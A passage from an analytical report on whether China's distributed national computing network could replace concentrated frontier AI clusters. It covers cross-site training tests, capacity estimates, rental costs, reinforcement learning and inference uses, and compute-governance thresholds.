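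Without the brief wait for slower sites, the model performed much worse. In a test with two generations of Google's chips, accepting each update as soon as it arrived kept all the chips busy but lowered the model's average score on image tests from 37.6 to 25.7. Waiting for every group avoided this drop but left chips idle for 16 per cent of the time. A short grace period gave a score of 37.0 with no time lost.

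That test also suggests a way to avoid some of the problems of mixing chips from different makers. If each site uses only one kind of chip, its chips can exchange results through their maker's software, and only the finished updates have to pass between different systems. The test used only Google's chips, though, so differences in rounding and software between, say, Huawei's and Cambricon's chips have yet to be tested this way.

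### Tests in China

China Telecom has reported two tests with models roughly the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. In the first, it divided 1,024 GPUs between sites 120 kilometres apart, combined pipeline and data parallelism, and reached more than 95 per cent of single-site efficiency, according to MEA Tech Watch's *China Telecom Deploys 800G/λ and C+L Technologies to Power Distributed Training*. The second used the same number of GPUs and a 500-kilometre link, according to Developing Telecoms' *China Telecom Completes Pilot Commercial Deployment of LLM Distributed Training*.

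The links were very fast. A single wavelength of light in the 120-kilometre fibre carried 800 Gbit/s, and a fibre can carry many wavelengths. At that speed, the gradients of a 175-billion-parameter model would take 3.5 seconds to send, compared with 28 seconds at 100 Gbit/s. The test is good evidence that a telecom company can make two neighbouring sites work almost like a single site, but the result may not hold for a customer with an ordinary leased line.

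Measuring efficiency also takes less time than training a model. Xiang and colleagues put the computing needed for GPT-3 at 3,640 PFLOPS-days. That would take about 25 days on 1,024 chips as fast as Nvidia's A100, running at 45 per cent of their rated speed. An engineer can measure the efficiency of such a system in an afternoon, so a figure of 95 per cent doesn't show that the link and both sites kept working for a month, or that anyone finished training the model.

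China Telecom's researchers have also worked with Huawei on a field test, described in *Real-World Validation of Long-Haul Cross-Datacenter Network for Large Language Model Training*. The reason for this work is the expected size of future models. 周, 孙 and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI大模型跨域训练池化调度技术体系白皮书*, another white paper from Purple Mountain Laboratories, that models with trillions of parameters will need tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, which a single site will struggle to house and power.

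The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which developed the H2 system for mixed chips, is working on the harder problem of training across distant sites that use different hardware. In July 2025 it released DeepLink, a system intended for long, stable training runs across such sites, according to PANews (2025). Its researchers later worked with a national computing laboratory on Li, Chen and colleagues' *Di-PS* (2026), a system in which clusters with different hardware train a model without staying synchronised. These projects are closer to what C2NET would need than China Telecom's tests are, but releasing software is not evidence that a model has been trained with it.

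The history of grid computing is a reason for caution. This attempt to pool distant computers began in the 1990s but never became the general utility its supporters had hoped for. At the workshop that Guo, Peng and colleagues recorded, Jin Hai of Huazhong University of Science and Technology gave unrealistic expectations of performance across sites as one reason.

### Training across American sites

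Google has used a method called Decoupled DiLoCo to train a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. Sending one full update in 16-bit numbers would take 38 to 96 seconds at those speeds, so exchanging gradients at every step would have been too slow to be practical. Douillard reports that Decoupled DiLoCo completed the training more than 20 times as fast as conventional methods would have.

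| Test | Sites | Link | Parameters | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues | Baidu's cloud and Cloud Brain | Up to 170 Mbit/s | 550 million | 85% of single-site speed |
| China Telecom (MEA Tech Watch) | 120 km apart | 800 Gbit/s per wavelength | 175 billion | Over 95% of single-site efficiency |
| China Telecom (Developing Telecoms) | 500 km apart | Installed fibre | 177 billion | Pilot commercial deployment |
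| Google (Douillard) | Four US regions | 2–5 Gbit/s | 12 billion | Over 20 times as fast as conventional methods |

The results in the last column use different baselines. China Telecom compared its system with a single site, which is the comparison a customer would care about. Google compared its system with a method that barely works over slow links, so the factor of 20 doesn't show how much speed Google lost by using four regions.

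American companies have also trained some of their largest models across several data centres. Google trained Gemini Ultra, its most capable model of 2023, this way, according to its technical report on Gemini. It used pipeline and tensor parallelism within blocks of up to 4,096 chips and data parallelism between the blocks, which stayed synchronised throughout. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had trained GPT-4.5 at more than one data centre.

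These products were at the frontier of their time, so a leading model can clearly be trained at several sites. But Google used its own private network, which was fast enough for the blocks to exchange gradients at every step, so it didn't need the less frequent exchanges that slow links require. The largest DiLoCo test in Google's 2026 publications used a much smaller model, with 12 billion parameters.

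Some developers train over the public internet. In 2024 Prime Intellect, an American start-up, used a version of DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a model with ten billion parameters, on machines in several countries. The project showed that independent owners of computers could finish training a useful model together, though it was far smaller than the leading models of that year.

### How C2NET's position differs

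Google's advantage over C2NET is that it owns the data centres, the chips and the network, and runs them all with the same software. It can reserve machines in four regions for the same month and restart them together if something goes wrong. Bandwidth doesn't explain the difference, because Qingyang's 100 Gbit/s channels have at least 20 times the capacity of the links in Google's four-region test.

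A training run across C2NET's centres would need several owners to reserve chips for the same weeks, install compatible software and agree who pays when one site fails. They would also have to trust one another with the model. Xiang and colleagues encrypted the traffic between Baidu and Peng Cheng and allowed only one server at each site to communicate with the outside. Encryption protects the updates in transit, but the other site still has to read them, and even a small part of a gradient can reveal some of the text it was computed from.

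DiLoCo could nevertheless suit one of C2NET's original aims, using idle machines. Douillard, Rush and colleagues studied a run in which four groups of chips trained a two-billion-parameter model and four more groups joined them for half of the work. Training took 25 per cent less time, while the same extra chips slightly slowed a conventional system, which had to reorganise itself and send gradients over longer distances. The 25 per cent is probably modelled rather than measured, because it is exactly what simple arithmetic gives if groups join and leave without any delay.

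Each site that joins needs enough memory to train the whole model, which for 100 billion parameters means at least 20 chips with 80 gigabytes each. A centre with 64 spare chips could take part, but if it joined a site with 6,400 of the same chips, it would add only 1 per cent to the computing power. The organisers would have to decide whether that was worth an additional contract, a security review and a network link that could fail.

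## Can distributed state computing replace concentrated frontier clusters?

A centre with 64 spare chips adds little to a large cluster, but China has a great many centres, and together they have more computing power than any known single site in the world. Supporters of a national network could therefore argue that it might replace a frontier cluster, meaning one large enough to train the most capable models of its time. That argument depends on four premises:

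1. China's centres have enough computing power in total.
2. Enough of it is free.
3. The chips can work on one model without losing most of their speed.
4. Somebody can commit them all to that model for weeks or months.

On paper, the centres' combined computing capacity is large enough. The argument that it could replace concentrated frontier clusters is weakest on how many chips are free and who could commit them, and better engineering would not solve either problem.

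### The national total and the largest sites

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates the computing power of data centres from satellite images, permits and company documents. It measures this power in H100-equivalents (H100e), each equal to the peak speed of one Nvidia H100, or about 1 PFLOPS. It estimates that China had about 2.2 million H100e at the end of June 2026 and 2.6 million at the end of September.

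| Site | Owner | H100e | Compared with Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | 100% |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle, for OpenAI | 1,019,000 | 69% |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon, for Anthropic | 818,000 | 55% |
| Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia | VNET campus; ByteDance may own the chips | 123,000 | 8% |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 81,000 | 5% |
| Cloud Brain III, Shenzhen (trial operation) | Peng Cheng Laboratory | 10,000 | 0.7% |

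The American figures come from Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which was updated on 23 November. The figures for the two Inner Mongolia sites are a few weeks older and come from Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* and *Huawei Horinger*. For Cloud Brain III, the table uses the 10,000 PFLOPS that 睿思网 reported in October.

China's September total is about 1.8 times the size of Colossus 2. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives the official figures some independent support. It adds up the AI chips that China has bought legally, smuggled in and made itself, and finds about 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside the country, compared with the official 1.6 million for the end of 2025.

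The largest Chinese sites are far smaller than the American ones, even allowing for wide margins of error. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) gives a range of 36,000 to 141,000 for Horinger, the top of which is less than a tenth of Colossus 2. It put Colossus 2 at 14 times the size of Horinger, but the ratio is now 18 because Epoch AI has since raised its figure for Colossus 2.

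In June, Epoch AI put another Chinese site, Alibaba's at Zhangbei near Beijing, at about 130,000. Cottier and Bye later found only two sites, VNET's at Ulanqab and Huawei's at Wuhu, that were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI may therefore have revised the Zhangbei figure, though a revision would not change the comparison much.

Qingyang's official capacity of 330 EFLOPS, or 330,000 H100-equivalents, is higher than any of these. But Qingyang is a park with at least 11 data-centre buildings, and Epoch AI treats neighbouring buildings as one site only if they share an owner or operator. Companies could join those buildings with a few kilometres of fibre, which would avoid nearly all the problems of distance. Qingyang is therefore a better candidate for a Chinese frontier cluster than C2NET.

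It would take about 148 machines of Cloud Brain III's present size to equal Colossus 2. The finished machine will have 16,000 PFLOPS, according to 财联社's *深圳“鹏城云脑Ⅲ”存储性能登全球榜首* (2026). Global Times' *Shenzhen powers up new intelligent computing cluster* (2026) reported that Shenzhen already has a separate cluster of Huawei chips with 14,000 PFLOPS, so the laboratory's machine may not be the largest there.

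The amount of computing needed at the frontier is also rising quickly. China's total grew by 146 per cent in the year to September, doubling about every nine months, while the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In November 2025, Epoch AI estimated that if trends continued, the largest training run two years later could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, nearly as much AI computing power as China had in total in September 2026.

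However, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* warns that developers don't necessarily use a whole site for one model. Epoch AI lists three users for Colossus 2: SpaceXAI, the coding company Cursor and Anthropic. A national network could therefore match a frontier training run without matching all of Colossus 2.

### How much would be left

A chip can't train a model while it is being used to answer customers' questions. Users in China seem to take up good chips quickly. 赵 (2026) reported in *“需求爆炸”！2026世界人工智能大会传出重要信号* that SCNet's 100,000-card system in Zhengzhou filled up within a week of opening in July. Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that in September Huawei shelved its plans to sell AI chips around the world because demand in China exceeded supply.

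Even busy sites have some slack. The data centres that Epoch AI tracks, most of them American, typically draw only 60 to 80 per cent of their maximum power because of idle time and maintenance. But much of that slack comes in short gaps, and a training run needs the same chips for weeks.

The free chips would then run more slowly because they are of different makes and far apart. Engineers have combined about 1,000 chips of mixed makes, and Google has trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions. Training on hundreds of thousands of mixed chips in dozens of cities would go far beyond those tests.

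*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) estimates one likely loss, the computing wasted when the sites' copies of a model drift apart. In its examples, 15 to 90 per cent of the computing remains useful before other losses are counted. The loss tends to grow with the number of sites and shrink as the model gets larger. The estimates are extrapolated from smaller experiments, and Google's tests with eight groups of chips lost almost nothing.

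The table below applies three losses to the September total. All the percentages are assumptions, chosen to show how quickly the losses multiply.

| Assumption | Optimistic | Middle | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of chips free for the job | 40% | 20% | 5% |
| Speed kept after mixing chips | 90% | 75% | 60% |
| Speed kept after joining distant sites | 90% | 70% | 40% |
| Share of the national total that remains | 32% | 10.5% | 1.2% |
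| Result in H100e | 842,000 | 273,000 | 31,000 |

The optimistic result slightly exceeds the capacity of Amazon's New Carlisle site. The middle result is more than twice the capacity of VNET's site at Ulanqab but less than a fifth of that of Colossus 2. On the pessimistic assumptions, the whole national network would do less than half the work of Huawei's single campus at Horinger. The figure for Colossus 2 should also be discounted for idle time and other users, but not for distance between sites.

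The share of chips available makes the most difference. If every AI chip in China were available, the country would still have the equivalent of 1.37 million H100s under the middle assumptions for mixing and distance, or 93 per cent of Colossus 2, but every AI service running on those chips would have to stop. If only 5 per cent were available, even perfect software and instant links would provide the equivalent of only 130,000 H100s, about the size of the Ulanqab site.

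Planners could avoid mixing chips by using only one kind, but they would then have fewer chips to use. Cottier and Bye estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026 and that each is equivalent to 0.76 of an H100, which makes 689,000 H100-equivalents in total. If a fifth of them were free and kept 70 per cent of their speed over long distances, they would supply about 97,000 H100-equivalents, less than the Ulanqab site alone.

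### What it would cost to commit the chips

Scheduling software can't make owners lend these chips, so somebody would have to rent them. In the middle case, the idle chips total 520 EFLOPS before any losses. DataCanvas charges 18 yuan an hour for computing power equal to one A100. At that price, renting the idle chips for 90 days would cost about 65 billion yuan, or $9.6 billion, which is more than the $8.4 billion Epoch AI estimates as the capital cost of the whole Ulanqab site.

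A customer that large would get a discount, but even at 6 yuan an hour, the bill would be about 22 billion yuan ($3.2 billion), nearly two-fifths of the cost of a site that would last for years. The site's owner would also have to pay for electricity, but a developer with this much money would normally do better to build its own cluster.

The calculation assumes that the developer can buy the chips. If Huawei can't deliver them and American export controls block the alternatives, renting idle chips may be the only way to get more computing power quickly. The commercial case for a national network is therefore strongest when new chips are scarce, although scarcity also leaves fewer good chips to share.

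The central government could try to order state companies to set aside their machines for one model. It would probably need an emergency to justify this, because banks, hospitals and factories would lose services they depend on. Private owners would also expect compensation.

### Pretraining a frontier model

Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. As of late 2026, a national network is a poor substitute for a large cluster in pretraining, but many Chinese developers wouldn't need a large cluster.

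Rahman gives Epoch AI's estimate that training GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The next table shows how long that much calculation would take if the chips ran at 35 per cent of their rated speed, about what the Shenzhen team achieved when it trained DeepSeek's model on Huawei chips.

| Machine | H100e | Days to repeat GPT-5's training |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud Brain III, trial operation | 10,000 | 218 |
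| Huawei, Horinger | 81,000 | 27 |
| VNET, Ulanqab | 123,000 | 18 |
| National network, middle assumptions | 273,000 | 8 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 1.5 |

One large Chinese site would therefore need less than three weeks to do as much calculation as a leading model of 2025 required. The national network could do it in eight days, but few developers would coordinate dozens of computing-centre owners to save ten days. The network would need about 16 months to train a model that Colossus 2 could train in three months, and newer models would probably have overtaken that model by then.

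The network would help only with training runs that are too large for the biggest Chinese site but small enough for the network to finish in time. On the middle assumptions, the network has little more than twice the computing power of the Ulanqab site. Epoch AI expects that site to reach 388,000 H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2027. The national total will grow too, but new chips will be much easier to use for training if they are at one site than if they are spread around the country.

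Meituan, the food-delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on a single cluster of 50,000 Chinese chips, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. If each chip were as fast as a 910C, the cluster would equal about 38,000 H100s. China Telecom also trained its Xing4.1-Preview on a single cluster. The model that Peng Cheng Laboratory and Baidu trained across two sites in 2022 was about 1,800 times smaller than Meituan's.

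A more promising plan would join a few large sites that use the same chips. VNET's site at Ulanqab and Huawei's at Horinger both use mainly the 910C and are roughly 150 kilometres apart, not much farther apart than the two sites in China Telecom's first test. Ulanqab and Horinger together have about 204,000 H100-equivalents. If the owners agreed, they could try this without a national scheduler.

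### Trial runs for reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers often improve a model with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, such as programming tasks. A program scores the attempts, and the developer trains the model to make the successful ones more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, so it is easy to spread over many sites.

The traffic is modest. A 200-gigabyte copy of a model with 100 billion parameters would cross a 10 Gbit/s link in less than three minutes. A million attempts of 10,000 tokens each are roughly 40 gigabytes of text, which would take about half a minute to send back. If a site went offline, it would lose only its unfinished attempts, which another site could repeat.

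Rahman also considers reinforcement learning easier to spread over several sites than pretraining. Running the model for reinforcement learning is probably the most useful thing a national network could do for a leading developer, because it would free the main cluster for training. A small group of chips can contribute if it has enough memory to run the model. A trillion-parameter model stored in 8-bit numbers needs at least 16 chips with 64 gigabytes each, and somewhat more for its working data.

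There are two obstacles. The attempts are most useful when they come from a recent version of the model, so each site needs regular updates. The developer also has to give every site a full copy of its newest model, which could be stolen. A company might accept that risk at three sites it knows well, but probably not at 50.

### Inference

Inference for ordinary users suits a network even better, and customers already buy it from distant sites. It also uses chips that count for little in a national total. By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million Nvidia H20s, which equal only 224,000 H100s in the total because they do arithmetic slowly. But ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 for inference because it reads memory quickly. China may therefore have more inference capacity than the official total suggests.

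Companies still prefer to run inference at a single site when they can. TechNode (2026) reported that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips at a site in Inner Mongolia. It intends to use them for inference and currently has no plans to train models on them. Epoch AI's projections for Horinger imply that each chip provides about half the computing power of an H100, so the installation would come to nearly 80,000 H100-equivalents.

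DeepSeek could in principle rent the same capacity at 50 sites, but a single site has one owner, one kind of chip and one maintenance team, and it keeps the model in one place. For inference, a national network is therefore most useful to companies too small to have their own site, and to large companies when demand rises faster than they can build.

### Small scientific jobs

Scientists who run many independent calculations have the least need for a single large machine. If a thousand simulations of different molecules don't depend on one another, each can run at a different computing centre.

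The system in Zhengzhou shows how small most shared jobs are. Cao Zhennan, a deputy director of China's national research centre for high-performance computers, told Zhao that it processes more than 150,000 jobs a day and has handled over 500,000 on its busiest day. If all 100,000 cards run around the clock, 150,000 jobs a day works out to an average of about 16 card-hours each. At the DataCanvas price, 16 hours on a chip as fast as an A100 would cost 288 yuan, so these users are unlikely to build their own clusters.

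SCNet as a whole has run 240 million jobs and has more than 1.4 million registered users. These figures come from the companies and institutes behind it, but they are good evidence that the service works and that many people want to share a large machine. The job count includes jobs run in the user's own city, such as a Zhengzhou user's job run in Zhengzhou, so it doesn't measure how often SCNet sends jobs from one city to another.

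### What planners are building

China's planners want large clusters as well as the network. Economic Daily noted that the premier's 2026 report to the legislature also called for very large AI clusters. The consultant Hou Yu told Xinhuanet that investment would focus on clusters of 100,000 chips or more, along with power supply, smaller centres in cities and a national platform for trading computing power.

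This is a sensible combination, because the clusters can train large models and the network can route jobs to the remaining capacity. It also means the best new chips will go where the network is least needed. GDS, a data-centre company, plans to spend more than 30 billion yuan in Ulanqab over five years, partly on clusters that draw about a gigawatt.

The most prominent example is the Sugon 8000, Sugon's machine at SCNet's core node. Sugon showed it in July at an AI conference in Shanghai, and it is China's first domestically made cluster of 100,000 cards, according to China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026). Sugon has started work on a second system of that size with a scientific institute in Beijing, according to *曙光8000正式落成，国产AI基础设施正式迈入十万卡时代* (2026), a promotional article in 今日热点网.

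The number of cards is a poor measure of the machine's speed. The machine uses processors from Hygon and other Chinese makers, and ChinaTalk estimates that each Hygon chip is about 0.17 times as fast as an H100, which would make 100,000 cards equal to about 17,000 H100s. Sugon's newer cards may be several times faster, but even if each matched a Huawei 910C, the total would be equal to 76,000 H100s, about 5 per cent of Colossus 2.

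The Sugon machine also devotes some of its circuitry to 64-bit arithmetic for science. According to 今日热点网, more than 70 applications have run on 10,000 of its cards, including simulations of proteins and turbulence. It is very large by Chinese standards, but Sugon designed it for a mixture of work rather than to train the largest possible AI model.

### American companies also need several sites

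Supporters of distributed computing can fairly reply that large clusters have limits too. A site that draws several gigawatts is hard to connect to a power grid, and American developers are looking for ways to train models across more than one site. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* describes multi-site training as a growing focus for the industry. Google has groups of campuses around Omaha and around Columbus, Ohio.

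Sevilla and Troynikov, whose 2025 study Rahman summarises, considered how developers might get around the limits of local power grids. They worked out an example with 23 large data centres, joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre and drawing 10 gigawatts in total, and concluded that training across them was technically feasible.

The methods are also improving. Rahman cites Covenant-72B, a 2026 model with 72 billion parameters, six times as many as the model Google trained across four regions. The sites compressed their updates to less than a hundredth of their usual size with negligible loss of quality, and spent 94.5 per cent of the time computing. Slow links have therefore not limited distributed training to small models.

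But the American plans are a poor precedent for C2NET. The 23 sites in Sevilla and Troynikov's example would draw an average of 435 megawatts each, about twice as much as the chips and servers at Ulanqab and more than twice as much as those at Horinger. An American company would link several giant sites because it had outgrown one, while C2NET would link many small sites because it has few giant ones. Many more owners would also have to agree to take part in C2NET.

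Electricity is also less of a limit in China. Cottier and Bye describe Chinese energy as abundant and attribute Huawei's lag behind Nvidia in chip performance and efficiency to American export controls. Spreading a training run over several sites gets around a local shortage of electricity, but it doesn't increase the supply of chips.

Better methods would help if they let sites with different owners join and leave a run easily. The losses for mixing and distance in the middle column would then shrink, and the result could rise from 273,000 to at most 520,000 H100-equivalents. The network would still be about a third the size of Colossus 2.

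### What national totals can and cannot measure

Foreign analysts often add up a country's chips to judge how well it can compete in AI. ChinaTalk's total for China of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, includes about one million that Chinese companies rent abroad. Such a total helps estimate how much inference a country can supply, or how many medium-sized models its companies can train at once, but it is much less useful for predicting who can train the largest model.

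Trivium China (2026) compared Inner Mongolia's total capacity, 277 EFLOPS in May, with that of Colossus 1, an older SpaceXAI campus in Memphis. The totals match, since Epoch AI gives Colossus 1 about 280,000 H100-equivalents. But Inner Mongolia's largest site had 123,000 at the time and Huawei's at Horinger had 41,000, so at least two-fifths of the region's capacity was elsewhere. A developer could use Colossus 1 for a single model far more easily than Inner Mongolia's separate sites.

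The rented capacity may matter more than its share of the total suggests. It seems that Chinese companies could train large models on it, because the whole job can run at one distant site, though ChinaTalk argues that the delay to distant sites probably prevents this. Epoch AI put one data centre in Johor, Malaysia, at about 280,000 H100-equivalents in April. It doesn't name the user, but a Chinese company that could rent a site like that would have more computing power in one place than the largest site in China has.

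An estimate meant to predict frontier training should therefore give at least three numbers: the national total, the largest site, and the most computing power that one organisation controls. The third is the hardest to find, because satellite images can't show who rents a building and Epoch AI's database covered only an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing power in September.

### Rules that count computing by site

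Some AI rules apply only to models trained with a great deal of computing. The European Union's AI Act requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A California law requires developers who use more than 10²⁶ to disclose safety information and report incidents. Both thresholds are based on the total operations used for a model, so splitting the training between sites doesn't exempt a developer.

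Other proposals would also register or inspect large clusters, because regulators can find a building more easily than they can count operations. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that limits on training work only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and models below the limit aren't dangerous. Distributed training weakens the first condition. Rahman concludes that a well-funded developer could spread a large training run over machines too small for the proposed registers, though at considerable extra cost.

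How soon this will matter at the frontier is disputed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes earlier work that calls it "unclear" whether training with little communication can keep up, but warns that within a decade regulators could become unable to detect frontier training runs by their physical size. The losses in China's case suggest that hiding a run across many small sites is much harder than running it openly at a few large ones.

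A site threshold set by American standards would leave out Chinese machines that can train models the law already covers. A rule that covered only sites above 200,000 H100-equivalents would miss both Ulanqab and Horinger, although either could exceed California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in under six weeks. Even Cloud Brain III could exceed the European threshold in 33 days.

Rahman recommends registering clusters by their memory as well as their speed, because each site in a distributed run must store a large part of the model. Rahman also proposes tracking chips, checking company accounts and encouraging whistleblowers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) argues that cloud companies would need to share information, since each might see only a harmless fraction of a run. It adds that work on identifying customers and monitoring their computing jobs isn't moving fast enough.

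China's monitoring platform could supply some of that information. If it recorded which chips were busy, who was using them and when, officials could notice that one customer had started jobs at 20 centres on the same day. C2NET would therefore be a poor place to hide a training run from the Chinese government. Foreign inspectors would need China's permission to see the same records. With satellite images alone, they would have little chance of telling whether centres in 20 cities were running one job or 20 separate ones.
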